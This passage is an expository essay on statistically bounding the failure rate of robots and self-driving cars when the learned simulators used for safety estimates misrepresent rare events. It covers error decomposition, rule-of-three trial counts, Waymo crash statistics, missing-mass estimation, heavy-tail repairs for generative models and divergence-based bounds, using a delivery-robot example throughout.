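# Bounding safety risk when a learned model of rare events is wrong

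## What a model-based safety estimate is and where it can go wrong

A model-based safety estimate is an estimate of how often a machine will fail. Engineers calculate it from a model of the machine and its surroundings rather than from a count of real failures, because the failures that matter most are rare. For example, a company can't practically send a delivery robot on ten million real trips to find out whether it hits someone once in a million, but it can simulate those trips and count the crashes without hurting anyone.

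Many newer simulators are learned, which means a training program fits them to recordings of real events instead of a person writing down the physics. A world model, for instance, is a learned model that predicts what happens next from the current state and an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions for its validity, while a learned one depends on its data and on the assumption that patterns in that data will hold elsewhere.

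Engineers already judge machines this way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes a study that used a learned simulator to rank eight versions of a robot's control software on five two-armed tasks and to detect safety violations, then checked the results against over 1,600 real trials. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a self-driving car's crash rate by testing it in simulated traffic built from recordings of ordinary driving. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe call for the same kind of estimate, and in all these cases errors in the model carry over into the estimate.

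### Scenarios, failures and two distributions

A scenario is one complete course of events that ends safely or in failure. For the delivery robot, a scenario is a whole trip from depot to doorstep, including the weather, the pedestrians and every move the robot makes. The scenarios that end in failure form the failure set, A. Someone has to decide which outcomes count as failures. A collision surely does, but a late parcel probably doesn't.

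A probability distribution assigns each scenario a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The true distribution, P, gives the probability of each kind of trip in the world. P is unknown, and we can only observe trips drawn from it. The model distribution, Q, gives the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the same trips. Adding up the probabilities of all scenarios in A gives the failure probability, which is P(A) in the world and Q(A) in the model. In the long run, P(A) is the share of real trips that fail.

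Failures differ in gravity, and the expected loss takes account of this. Give each scenario a number for the harm it does, multiply by its probability and add up the results. If one trip in 1,000 ends with a crushed parcel, counted as 20, and one in a million with an injury, counted as 1,000,000, the expected loss per trip is 0.02 + 1 = 1.02, nearly all of it from the rarer event. When every failure counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the expected loss equals the failure probability. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, adopt this simple scoring and call the result the residual risk. (Embodied AI systems are those with a physical body, such as vehicles and robots.)

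Suppose now that the robot's learned simulator gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, or one failure in a million trips. The simulator omits open cellar hatches in the pavement because none appeared in its training recordings. In the real city, the robot meets an open hatch on 1 trip in 100,000 and always falls in. The true failure probability is then 10⁻⁵ from the hatches plus very nearly 10⁻⁶ from everything else, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That is an average of about eleven failures per million trips, where the company expected one.

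More simulation would not help. If the company runs a billion simulated trips and counts 1,000 failures, it can place the simulator's failure rate within about 6 percent of 10⁻⁶, with 95 percent confidence. But this is the failure rate under Q, and the company needs the rate under P. A difference between Q and P that more samples from Q can neither reveal nor remove is a misspecification. This one affects only one trip in 100,000, so the simulator would do very well in any test of average accuracy. For similar reasons, Wang and colleagues warn that nobody can infer safety from predictive accuracy alone. Zou (2026), of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York, gives a different reason in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but a safety argument requires knowing how the risk changes when visibility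 itself changes.

### Three sources of error

The hatch is an example of a fault in the model of the surroundings. An estimate can also be wrong because the company ran too few simulated trips, or because the simulated robot does not behave like the real one.

Too few runs cause sampling error. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch of a million simulated trips has a 37 percent chance of containing no failures, and a careless company would then report a rate of zero. More runs fix this error, although rare events require a very large number. Another error, which more runs do not fix, comes from a wrong model of the system. For example, the real robot may need longer to brake on wet leaves than the simulated one, or its camera image may smear in the rain when the simulated image does not. A wrong model of the surroundings should be treated separately because the remedies differ. Engineers can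 measure a robot's brakes on a test track, but they can't learn there how often hatches are open across a city.

He and colleagues turn these three sources into an inequality. Write r for the share of simulated trips that failed, which is the only number the company actually has. Write M for a mixed distribution, that of the real robot moving through the simulated surroundings. Then

P(A) = r + [Q(A) − r] + [M(A) − Q(A)] + [P(A) − M(A)].

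There is nothing deep in this line; on the right, everything but P(A) cancels. But each bracket isolates one error. Q(A) − r is the sampling error, the gap between the simulator's exact failure rate and the rate in a finite number of runs. M(A) − Q(A) is what changes when the real robot replaces the simulated one and the surroundings stay simulated. P(A) − M(A) is what changes when the real surroundings then replace the simulated ones. A bracket can be negative, so He and colleagues put its absolute value in its place, which can only make the right-hand side larger:

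P(A) ≤ r + |Q(A) − r| + |M(A) − Q(A)| + |P(A) − M(A)|.

If the right-hand side lies below some tolerable level θ, so does the true failure probability. That is their Theorem 1.

In the delivery robot example, after a billion runs r is 10⁻⁶ and the sampling error is almost certainly below 10⁻⁷. If the simulated robot is perfect, the system term is zero. The surroundings term is 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, as it should be. But we can fill in the surroundings term only because we invented the example. The company knows r and can bound the sampling error with ordinary statistics. The other two terms depend on how the real robot and the real city behave, and the surroundings term contains P(A), the probability the company wants to bound. Anyone who could calculate it would not need the theorem. At this stage He and colleagues have an accounting of errors, which becomes a usable bound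 only when somebody supplies an upper limit for both model terms from outside the simulator. The absolute values also make the bound looser. If the simulated robot is too clumsy and the simulated street too safe, the two errors partly cancel in reality, but the inequality adds them.

He and colleagues call the system term challenging to calculate and the surroundings term hard to quantify. They suggest research directions for both, such as collecting paired samples from simulation and reality, or estimating how much more often a scenario occurs in one distribution than in the other. *Memphis* (2026), a study of a simulated task for AI agents, has the same problem. It derives a limit on how far the simulator's errors can move an agent's score, but states that the limit gives no numerical guarantee because nobody estimated the errors that go into it.

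The inequality also assumes that we can recognise a failure. A learned simulator may produce only video or a string of internal numbers, so another program must judge whether the trip ended in failure. *Physical AI* treats this program as a separate source of error because it can mistake failures for successes and vice versa. The scheme of He and colleagues assumes that the rule for labelling a scenario safe or unsafe is correct.

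Errors in the model can make a system look either safer or less safe than it is. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which deals with robots that check their safety against a world model as they move, notes that a faulty prediction can make such a robot too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. There is some evidence of the more dangerous error. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran the same robot control software in seven world models and in reference environments, and compared the failures. On RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks, the world models misstated the frequency of planning and execution failures by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. The researchers also picked pairs of nearly identical scenes in which the software succeeded less often in one scene than in the other. The world models understated this difference in 95.2 percent of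 cases on RoboTwin. However, the reference for RoboTwin was itself a conventional simulator, and the comparison of failure types used 50 runs for each task and version of the software, so the smallest rate it could register was 2 percent. The study shows that learned simulators blur the boundary between success and failure, but not how well they estimate failure rates as low as one in a million.

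### Taking out what somebody can prove safe

He and colleagues add a refinement that uses a set Ω of scenarios for which somebody has formally verified, or proved mathematically, that no failure occurs. For the robot, these might be trips at crawling speed along an empty, level pavement. Every failure therefore lies outside Ω, so the company only needs to simulate trips outside it.

Say that Ω covers 99 percent of trips. Every simulated trip now falls in the 1 percent where failures can happen, so a million runs are as useful as a hundred million spread over all trips, provided the company multiplies the failure rate it finds there by 0.01. The supplement to the paper states as a second theorem that splitting off Ω reduces the overall error. The proof shows that the sampling error typically shrinks, though not always, since a small sample can be lucky. Both model terms stay exactly the same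 because Ω contained no failures to miscount. The hatches still add 10⁻⁵ to the true rate when Ω is split off.

The factor 0.01 describes the real world, and the proof assumes that the simulator has it approximately right. If the real robot goes outside Ω twice as often as the simulated one, the model terms grow, and no number of runs will reveal the discrepancy. The verification of Ω also rests on premises. If those premises don't mention hatches, a trip past an open hatch could be wrongly included in Ω and would then never be tested.

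### How small the tolerable risk is

He and colleagues cite three levels of risk below which large-scale use might be acceptable: 5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes "per population" for self-driving vehicles, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. The robot level means one failure in 10,000 objects. For aircraft, a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years in the air. The three figures have different units and histories, and two of them don't mean what they seem to mean.

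The vehicle figure goes back to a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, and it concerns deaths, not crashes. According to a press summary, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), the researchers asked a convenience sample of 499 Tianjin residents about various levels of traffic risk, and half of them answered about self-driving vehicles. Half of that group would accept 1/350 of the current worldwide risk of death in traffic, which is 17.4 per 100,000 people. That works out to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person. Crashes far outnumber deaths, so applying the same number to crashes is much stricter. The survey also found that self-driving vehicles would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, a standard 70 to nearly 90 times looser than the figure He and colleagues quote.

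The aircraft figure is a limit for each catastrophic failure condition, not for the aircraft as a whole. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, traces it to the certification of Concorde. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that an aircraft's systems can fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways and divided by that number to get 10⁻⁹ per hour for each, so a different assumption would have given a different limit.

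Still, the failure rates are low enough that the hatch matters. If the city permitted the delivery robot 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per trip, the robot would pass because its estimated failure rate is a fifth of that limit, but its true rate would be more than twice the limit.

### A bound on the average or a proof for every case

A limit of this kind restricts the average over all trips, so it allows failures as long as they are rare enough. Formal verification has traditionally aimed to prove that the system is safe in every possible scenario, so that A is empty. He et al. call the first aim provable probabilistic safety and the second provable deterministic safety, and they argue that research should move to the probabilistic one.

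Their argument is mainly about feasibility. A household robot or a driverless car operates in open-ended surroundings and runs on large neural networks, and the time needed to verify such a network may grow exponentially with its size. Simplifying the problem makes the verdict conservative, because the method has to class many safe states as unsafe to cover every odd case, and a robot that obeys it may be of no use. He and colleagues know of no autonomous vehicle that has been shown to be crash-free in real traffic. A bound on average risk lets engineers use statistics, gives a regulator a definite threshold for permitting deployment, and can be lowered step by step as the system improves. The driving study that estimates crash rates in simulated traffic adds an argument for probabilistic testing. Its first author, Henry Liu, is also one of He's co-authors. Liu and colleagues observe that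 cars built on deep learning do not behave deterministically, so passing a fixed list of tests is weak evidence of safety. They also cite a finding that over 90 percent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

An average failure rate promises nothing about a particular case. Every customer may be quoted the same rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but a customer whose doorstep lies behind an open hatch never gets a parcel. The average also depends on how often things happen, so a bound on P(A) can fail if hatches start to stand open every morning instead of once a year. A proof that covers every scenario would still hold, though neither the proof nor the bound holds for a hatch that its model leaves out. Where people adapt to the machine or try to defeat it, there may be no stable frequencies to learn, so He and colleagues propose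 treating such behaviour as adversarial and assuming the reasonable worst case. A software update can also change the robot's behaviour enough to invalidate the old bound, so they would repeat the proof after each update.

He et al. consider their probabilistic guarantee as reliable as the deterministic one. That is fair only once someone has bounded the two model terms. The FAA, which has worked to such numbers for far longer, is more cautious. It generally considers a quantitative analysis alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, and alongside the 10⁻⁹ figure it keeps a deterministic rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

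## Why learned models get rare failures wrong

The delivery robot's training recordings contain no open hatches, but this may be due to chance rather than carelessness. If the robot meets a hatch on 1 trip in 100,000 and the company recorded 100,000 trips, there is a 37 percent chance that no recording shows one. With 10,000 recordings, the chance is 90 percent. Most of the trouble learned models have with rare failures starts because even a large set of recordings can miss them.

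### How many trials a small rate takes

Suppose the company sends the robot on N real trips instead of simulating them, and sees no failure. If each trip fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

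To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶, the company therefore needs three million trips without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. A robot that barely meets the target is also unlikely to pass the test. If its true rate is exactly 10⁻⁶, it has a 5 percent chance of completing three million trips without a failure, and even a robot ten times safer has only a 74 percent chance.

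Measuring a rate takes more trials than bounding it. In N trials the company can expect Np failures, give or take about √(Np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). An error of 10 percent therefore takes 100 failures, which at a rate of 10⁻⁶ means 10⁸ trials. Plain sampling in a simulator needs just as many, but 10⁸ simulated trips may be feasible, and importance sampling can reduce the number. The company can't run that many trips on real pavements, and only real trips are drawn from P.

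### Robotaxi miles and road deaths

Driverless taxis show how much we can learn by counting real events. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, publishes its mileage and crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts the American death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, citing government figures, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02. At these rates, about three people would have died if humans had driven the same distance as Waymo's cars.

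Waymo's serious-injury measure includes deaths, so it does not show whether anyone died in the 271.3 million miles. If nobody did, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which equals the human rate for 2025 and slightly exceeds the latest one. Even a record without a death would therefore not quite show, at 95 percent confidence, that the cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Showing that they kill at most half as many would take nearly 600 million miles without a death. Measuring a death rate near the human level to within 10 percent would take about 100 deaths, or ten billion miles. Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so ten billion miles would take nearly fifty years at that pace.

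The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. Waymo's miles also come from many versions of the software, and a strict reading of the rule would count each version's miles separately.

Injuries are common enough to count. Over the same distance, Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 predicted by its benchmark for human drivers. A count of 3 could easily occur by chance if the long-run average were 8, but hardly if it were 58. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to the figures in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed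 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Crash counts become small again when the data are split by city. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta. According to company figures quoted by CleanTechnica in June, a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same miles. A driver of exactly average safety would have a 30 percent chance of having none over that distance. With the mileage added since then, the expected number is about 1.9 and the chance of having none is about 15 percent.

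If serious injuries fall by 95 percent, deaths probably fall a good deal too. But that assumes the two fall together, and too few miles have been driven so far to confirm this. Fatal crashes may have different causes from other crashes, such as another driver's extreme speed.

### The curse of rarity

A learned model has a further problem besides the shortage of failures, which is that training makes poor use of the few it has. Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, trace much of the slow progress of self-driving cars to this. (Liu is the Henry Liu of the driving study in the previous section.)

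Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in steps. At each step, the program calculates a gradient for every example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to improve the result on that example. The program then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Liu and Feng suppose that only a fraction ρ of the examples are critical, meaning they carry information about safety, and that the rest contribute noise that averages to zero.

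The ordinary way to average gradients uses all of them unchanged. An alternative sets the gradients of normal examples to zero and keeps only those of critical examples. Both give the right direction on average, but Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the ordinary average is at least 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the program needs at least a million times as many examples to get an equally steady direction.

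The proof assumes that the gradients of normal examples are typically as large as those of critical ones. Liu and Feng think this plausible early in training, when the parameters are still nearly random. Later, a network that handles normal driving well should have small gradients on normal examples, so the penalty should be milder than 1/ρ. Batches without critical examples are still a problem. If one recording in 100,000 shows a hatch and a batch holds 1,000 recordings, 99 batches in 100 have no hatch.

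Liu and Feng recommend training only on critical examples, but someone has to decide which examples are critical. The network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what avoids a crash. Most of a crash recording, up to the moment when another car swerves, may be irrelevant. Unlike a driving program, a simulator must also reproduce how often crashes and near misses happen. If engineers fit it only to those events, it gets their frequencies wrong, and the engineers must restore them by weighting.

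Now suppose the simulator does include hatches but gives them a probability of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁵. A common training score is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The hundredfold error worsens this score by only about 0.00004 per trip, so training does almost nothing to correct it. Gupta and Deo (2026), in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, give the same diagnosis for generative models in general: training fits the bulk of the data, and rare events have little influence on the result. Liu and Feng point out that a self-driving car will be too cautious if its model overestimates how often other drivers do something dangerous, and will fail in unexpected ways if the model underestimates it.

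### Outcomes nobody has seen yet

Better training can't help with events that are missing from the data, but knowing their total probability would still be useful. Statisticians call this total the missing mass, and they have a way to estimate it.

Suppose the company sorts 1,000 recorded encounters on the pavement into kinds, such as dogs, prams and scaffolding, and 30 kinds appear exactly once. The missing mass is the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet on the list. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of encounters, here 30/1,000, or 3 percent.

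We can see why this works by removing each encounter from the data in turn and looking for its kind among the other 999. Only the thirty singletons have no match, so 30 of the 1,000 encounters would have been of a new kind. More generally, a kind with probability p appears exactly once in n encounters with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the probability of that kind multiplied by the probability that it does not appear in n − 1 encounters. Summed over all kinds, this is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 encounters. The result holds for any distribution, provided the encounters are independent.

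Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can learn the missing mass to within a fixed relative error for every distribution. Suppose the unrecorded kinds of hazard have a total probability of 10⁻⁷ per trip in one city and 10⁻⁹ in another, and the cities are otherwise the same. A company that records a million trips in either city will probably meet none of these hazards; even in the worse city, the chance of meeting none is 90 percent. The recordings from the two cities then look alike, so any method must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by a factor of ten or more for at least one of them.

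More data would distinguish these two cities. The theorem is stronger because it shows that, for every method, there is a fixed distribution on which the method keeps failing at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

Mossel and Ohannessian construct it from outcomes whose probabilities halve each time: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They split every outcome after the first into a pair that shares its probability in the ratio 1 to 3, and leave open which member gets the larger share. Suppose a sample contains every outcome before some pair, one member of that pair, and nothing after it. The missing mass is then the probability of the other member plus that of all the later pairs. The later pairs together are exactly as probable as this one, so the missing mass is 1¾ times the pair's probability if the absent member has the larger share, and 1¼ times if it has the smaller. The sample is the same in both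 cases, but the true values are in the ratio 7 to 5, so no estimate can be off by less than a sixth of the true value in both. An opponent who knows the estimation method can therefore go through the pairs in order and, in each, give the larger share to whichever member makes the method fail there.

The proven failure is slight. At certain sample sizes, the relative error exceeds 0.01 percent with a probability above 0.01 percent. The researchers made no serious attempt to improve these constants. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of arbitrary precision for every distribution, but it doesn't show that estimates are wildly wrong in practice. The example of the two cities is more worrying for a safety engineer, who has one data set and can't wait for it to grow.

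Good–Turing still has a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it only bounds absolute error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With a million encounters the error is about 0.001, which is excellent if the missing mass is 3 percent but useless if it is 10⁻⁶. An estimator that always returns zero would also have a small absolute error in the long run, because the missing mass shrinks as the data grow, but its relative error would always be 100 percent.

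Relative accuracy is possible, but it requires knowing or assuming how the probabilities fall off where there are no data. In the halving list, the number of singletons averages about 1.4 however large the sample size n is, so the Good–Turing estimate keeps fluctuating between 0, 1/n, 2/n and 3/n. If the probabilities fall off more slowly, for instance as a power of the outcome's rank, the number of singletons grows with the sample and the fluctuations become relatively small. Good–Turing can then estimate the missing mass to any relative precision, given enough data. Rare events are therefore easier to predict when there are many kinds of them. For a list that falls off quickly, a precise formula for the distribution with only a few unknown parameters can also give relative accuracy.

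The company can find an upper bound without such knowledge. If it lists the kinds of hazard from its first trips, and N further trips reveal no new kind, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/N on the probability that a trip involves an unlisted kind. This bound is safe, but the company has to go back to counting trips to get it.

Mossel and Ohannessian prove a parallel result about the sizes of events instead of their kinds. No method can learn, for every distribution, the chance that the next value will exceed the largest so far. A generative model still gives an estimate of that chance, but the estimate may depend largely on how the model was built.

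### Why Gaussian noise makes thin tails

Many generative models draw random noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and use a trained network to turn it into an output such as a street scene or a rainfall map. Gaussian noise has a very light tail, so the probability of exceeding a value falls extremely fast as the value grows. Insurance claims, share prices and some kinds of weather have heavy tails, in which that probability falls more slowly than any exponential function. In the common power-law case, doubling the value divides the probability of exceeding it by a constant.

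*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) proved that Lipschitz networks can't turn a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one. A network is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Networks made of linear layers and the usual activation functions have this property.

The proof starts from the Lipschitz property, which limits the size of the output T(z) to at most |T(0)| + L|z|. The output can therefore exceed a large value t only if the size of the noise, |z|, exceeds (t − |T(0)|)/L. Because the noise is Gaussian, the probability of that falls roughly as exp(−t²/2L²), which eventually drops below any power law. A larger L slows the decay, but the tail remains Gaussian.

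If L = 10 and T(0) = 0, with a single noise variable, an output beyond 50 requires noise beyond five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. An output beyond 100 requires noise beyond ten standard deviations, and its probability is at most 1.5 × 10⁻²³. Suppose the true distribution agrees with the model at 50 but follows a power law in which doubling the value quarters the probability of exceeding it. The true probability of exceeding 100 is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the model's estimate is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁶.

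Jaini and colleagues also tested this on Real-NVP, an early normalizing flow, which is a generative model made of invertible steps. They measured tail weight with a coefficient that is higher for heavier tails. The coefficient was 0.81 for the target data but 0.15 for the trained model, the same as for the noise.

The theorem concerns what happens as values go to infinity, so it may not matter for a particular machine. A robot's speed and a pavement's slope have physical maximums, so a light tail is correct for them. Even where the true tail is heavy, a light-tailed model can fit well in the range that the data cover. In *Radial Tail Repair*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026) tested ordinary diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on artificial heavy-tailed data. The models were reasonably accurate up to values that occur once in 10,000 draws, but produced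 too few extremes beyond that. Such a model may be adequate if gusts strong enough to topple the robot come once in 1,000 trips, but will probably underestimate the risk by a lot if they come once in a million.

The hatch shows another limit of the theorem because it is a different kind of event, not an extreme value of any variable. A simulator could model the tails of wind, rain and speed perfectly and still leave the hatch out.

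### Repairing the tail

Several methods from 2026 avoid the theorem's restriction. In *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, Pachebat (2026) replaces each value x in the data with sign(x) log(1 + |x|) and trains an ordinary model on the result. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which an ordinary network can handle. He then reverses the transformation on the generated samples, which exponentiates them and restores the heavy tail. Exponentiation is not Lipschitz, but it takes place outside the network, so the theorem doesn't apply to the network and the exponentiation together.

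Pachebat compared tail annealing with three earlier methods designed for heavy tails, using artificial data with 10 to 100 variables and 10,000 training samples. On one measure, the mean of the worst 1 percent of values, the median error was 20 to 27 percent for tail annealing and 42 to 88 percent for the earlier methods. Tail annealing was still unreliable for the heaviest tails, where the variance is infinite. With ten variables, 14 percent of its runs on these tails ended in what Pachebat classes as catastrophic failure, compared with 8 percent for the best of the earlier methods. With 20 or more variables, the failure rate was 2 to 4 percent for tail annealing and 24 to 59 percent for the earlier methods. For somewhat lighter tails, tail annealing had no such failures. These are real gains, but the rarest level he measured was the value exceeded once in 1,000 draws, a probability 1,000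 times higher than 10⁻⁶.

Cherkaoui and colleagues correct the trained model's output without changing the model. They describe each sample by its distance from the centre and its direction. In many heavy-tailed distributions, the distance follows a power law far enough from the centre and is nearly independent of the direction there. They look for the point where this begins, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples, and fit a power law to each set. If the model produces too few extremes, they stretch the generated ones outward until the two fits agree.

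Their experiments come close to a test with held-out extremes. The models had 25,000 training samples. On artificial data with 150 variables, the researchers compared the models' output with 5 million fresh draws, out to values exceeded once in 100,000 draws. For any one variable, the training set would include such a value only about one time in four. Ordinary diffusion models underestimated the probability of extreme values in this range, more so as the values became rarer, and the correction restored much of the missing probability. The pattern was similar for hourly rainfall in 150 cities in each of two regions, though those data allowed a comparison only out to values exceeded 1 time in 1,000.

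The model t-EDM, which starts from heavy-tailed noise, produced a tail that looked good in 150 dimensions because of the noise its designers chose. It had learned very little about extremes from the data. When Cherkaoui and colleagues switched off the trained network, leaving only the starting noise and the sampling procedure, the far tail came out almost the same. The same type of model did learn something about the tail from the same number of samples when the data was a single variable, the sizes of American wildfires. The trouble in 150 dimensions therefore seems to be a shortage of data more than a fault in the design.

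The correction leaves directions unchanged, so it can't fix a model that is wrong about which cities flood together. It also sometimes overcorrected on the wildfires, because they only approximately followed a power law.

A third approach changes where generation starts. A diffusion model learns to undo a process that adds Gaussian noise to data, and it usually starts from pure Gaussian noise. In *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) point out that heavy-tailed data remain heavy-tailed after any finite time of adding Gaussian noise, so the usual starting distribution is wrong in the tail. They train a normalizing flow with a suitable tail to generate the starting points, which the diffusion model then refines. Their gain is mainly theoretical. For any data distribution, they bound the total error by the sum of the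 errors from the starting distribution, the network and the step size. The guarantee fails when the data are heavy-tailed and the start is Gaussian. However, the bound is on a distance between whole distributions, and as the training score example shows, an average discrepancy can be small even when the probability of a rare event is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

All these repairs assume that the pattern at the start of the tail continues further out. Extreme value theory gives conditions under which this is reasonable. Gupta and Deo, who rely on the theory for a related method, note that their method may fail if the mechanism behind the extremes changes as they get larger, or if one source of extremes dominates at moderate levels and another further out. Such changes are hard to rule out in safety work. For example, each extra millimetre of rain may slow the robot a little more, until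 the drains overflow and the pavement floods.

### Training data without any extremes

*Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (Chang and Sapsis, 2025) studies the case where the training data contain no extreme events. If each sample has probability δ of being extreme, the chance that n independent samples include no extremes is (1 − δ)^n, the same formula that the rule of three is based on. When an extreme has a probability of 1 in 10,000, about 500 samples will include none 95 percent of the time.

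They then ask how far the distribution of the model's outputs must be from the true one. They measure this by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It can't be smaller than the difference between the two distributions' averages. That difference is made up of the model's net error on extremes and its net error on everything else. If the net error on everything else is at most a fraction C of the net error on extremes, with C below 1, it can't fully cancel the error on extremes, and the distance is at least (1 − C) times the net error on extremes.

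The argument assumes that the model does worse on extremes than elsewhere. This is plausible when the model has no data on extremes, but the theorem does not prove it. The resulting bound can also be tiny. Suppose that on 1 day in 10,000 the true rainfall is 200 millimetres and the model gives 80. This adds 0.012 millimetres to the average error. If C is a quarter, the theorem guarantees a distance of at least 0.009 millimetres. Nobody would notice that in a table of average errors, but on that day the drains would have to handle 120 millimetres more rain than the model predicted.

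Chang and Sapsis supply the missing information from elsewhere. During training, they require an informative quantity, such as the highest rainfall on the map, to follow a distribution taken from physical theory, unlabelled data or just a hypothesis. The model must then both fit the data and produce extremes at the prescribed rate. They tested this on five problems, including sharpening coarse rainfall maps, after removing all the extremes of interest from the training data. They report that the models could generate extremes beyond any in that data. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the frequency of the extremes comes from the prescribed distribution and can be no more reliable than that distribution.

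### What large pretrained world models add

The most promising source of outside information may be the video on which companies now train general world models. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a driving simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D scenes. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, but Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce the data its cars receive from cameras and from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can describe in plain words a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture or an elephant in the road, and the model can simulate these scenes even if Waymo's cars have never encountered them.

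This helps with the hatch problem. A model that has learned from videos of many cities may well include open hatches even if the delivery company never recorded one, and an engineer who thinks of hatches can request them. The benefit is greatest for hazards that are well known elsewhere but new to the company. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo accepts that it can't find every unusual case on the road, and uses simulation to discover and test some of the rarest in advance.

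Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often cars meet open hatches. The contribution of hatches to P(A) is the probability of meeting an open hatch multiplied by the probability of falling into it. With 1,000 simulated hatches, the company can estimate the second probability if the scenes are realistic enough, but not the first. If hatches appear because an engineer typed the word, their frequency in the simulator depends on how often engineers type it. If the model generates streets unprompted, the frequencies reflect its training videos, and people are much more likely to film an elephant in the road than an empty road. Waymo presents its model as a way to prepare the cars for rare events and gives no estimate of how often they occur.

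The missing number has to come from records of the real world. Tornadoes have long weather records. A fleet that drives four million miles a week can count events that happen once in a million miles, because it will see about four a week. The delivery company has no such fleet, but it could ask the city how many hatches city workers open in a year and how long the hatches stay open, or send someone out to look. Hazards that nobody has thought to ask about remain in the missing mass.

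## From a gap between distributions to a bound on failure

The inequality of He and colleagues requires an upper limit on the simulator's errors. One way to get this limit is to measure how far the model distribution Q is from the true distribution P as a whole, then calculate how probable failure could be under P at that distance. The distance measures used here, called divergences, are total variation, Kullback–Leibler (KL), chi-square and Rényi.

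All of these divergences can be calculated from the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is how many times more often scenario x occurs in the world than in the model. If the simulator gives open hatches a probability of 1 in 10 million per trip and the robot meets one on 1 trip in 100,000, the ratio for those trips is 100. The divergences differ in how much weight they give to a large ratio on a few rare trips, and the resulting bounds on a small failure probability differ by factors of thousands.

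For now, we assume the value of the divergence is known, although nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the Wasserstein distance from the previous section, among other measures. The formulas below use sums over scenarios; for continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums.

### Total variation

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

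TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is also the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of scenarios. The failure set A is one such set, so

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q).

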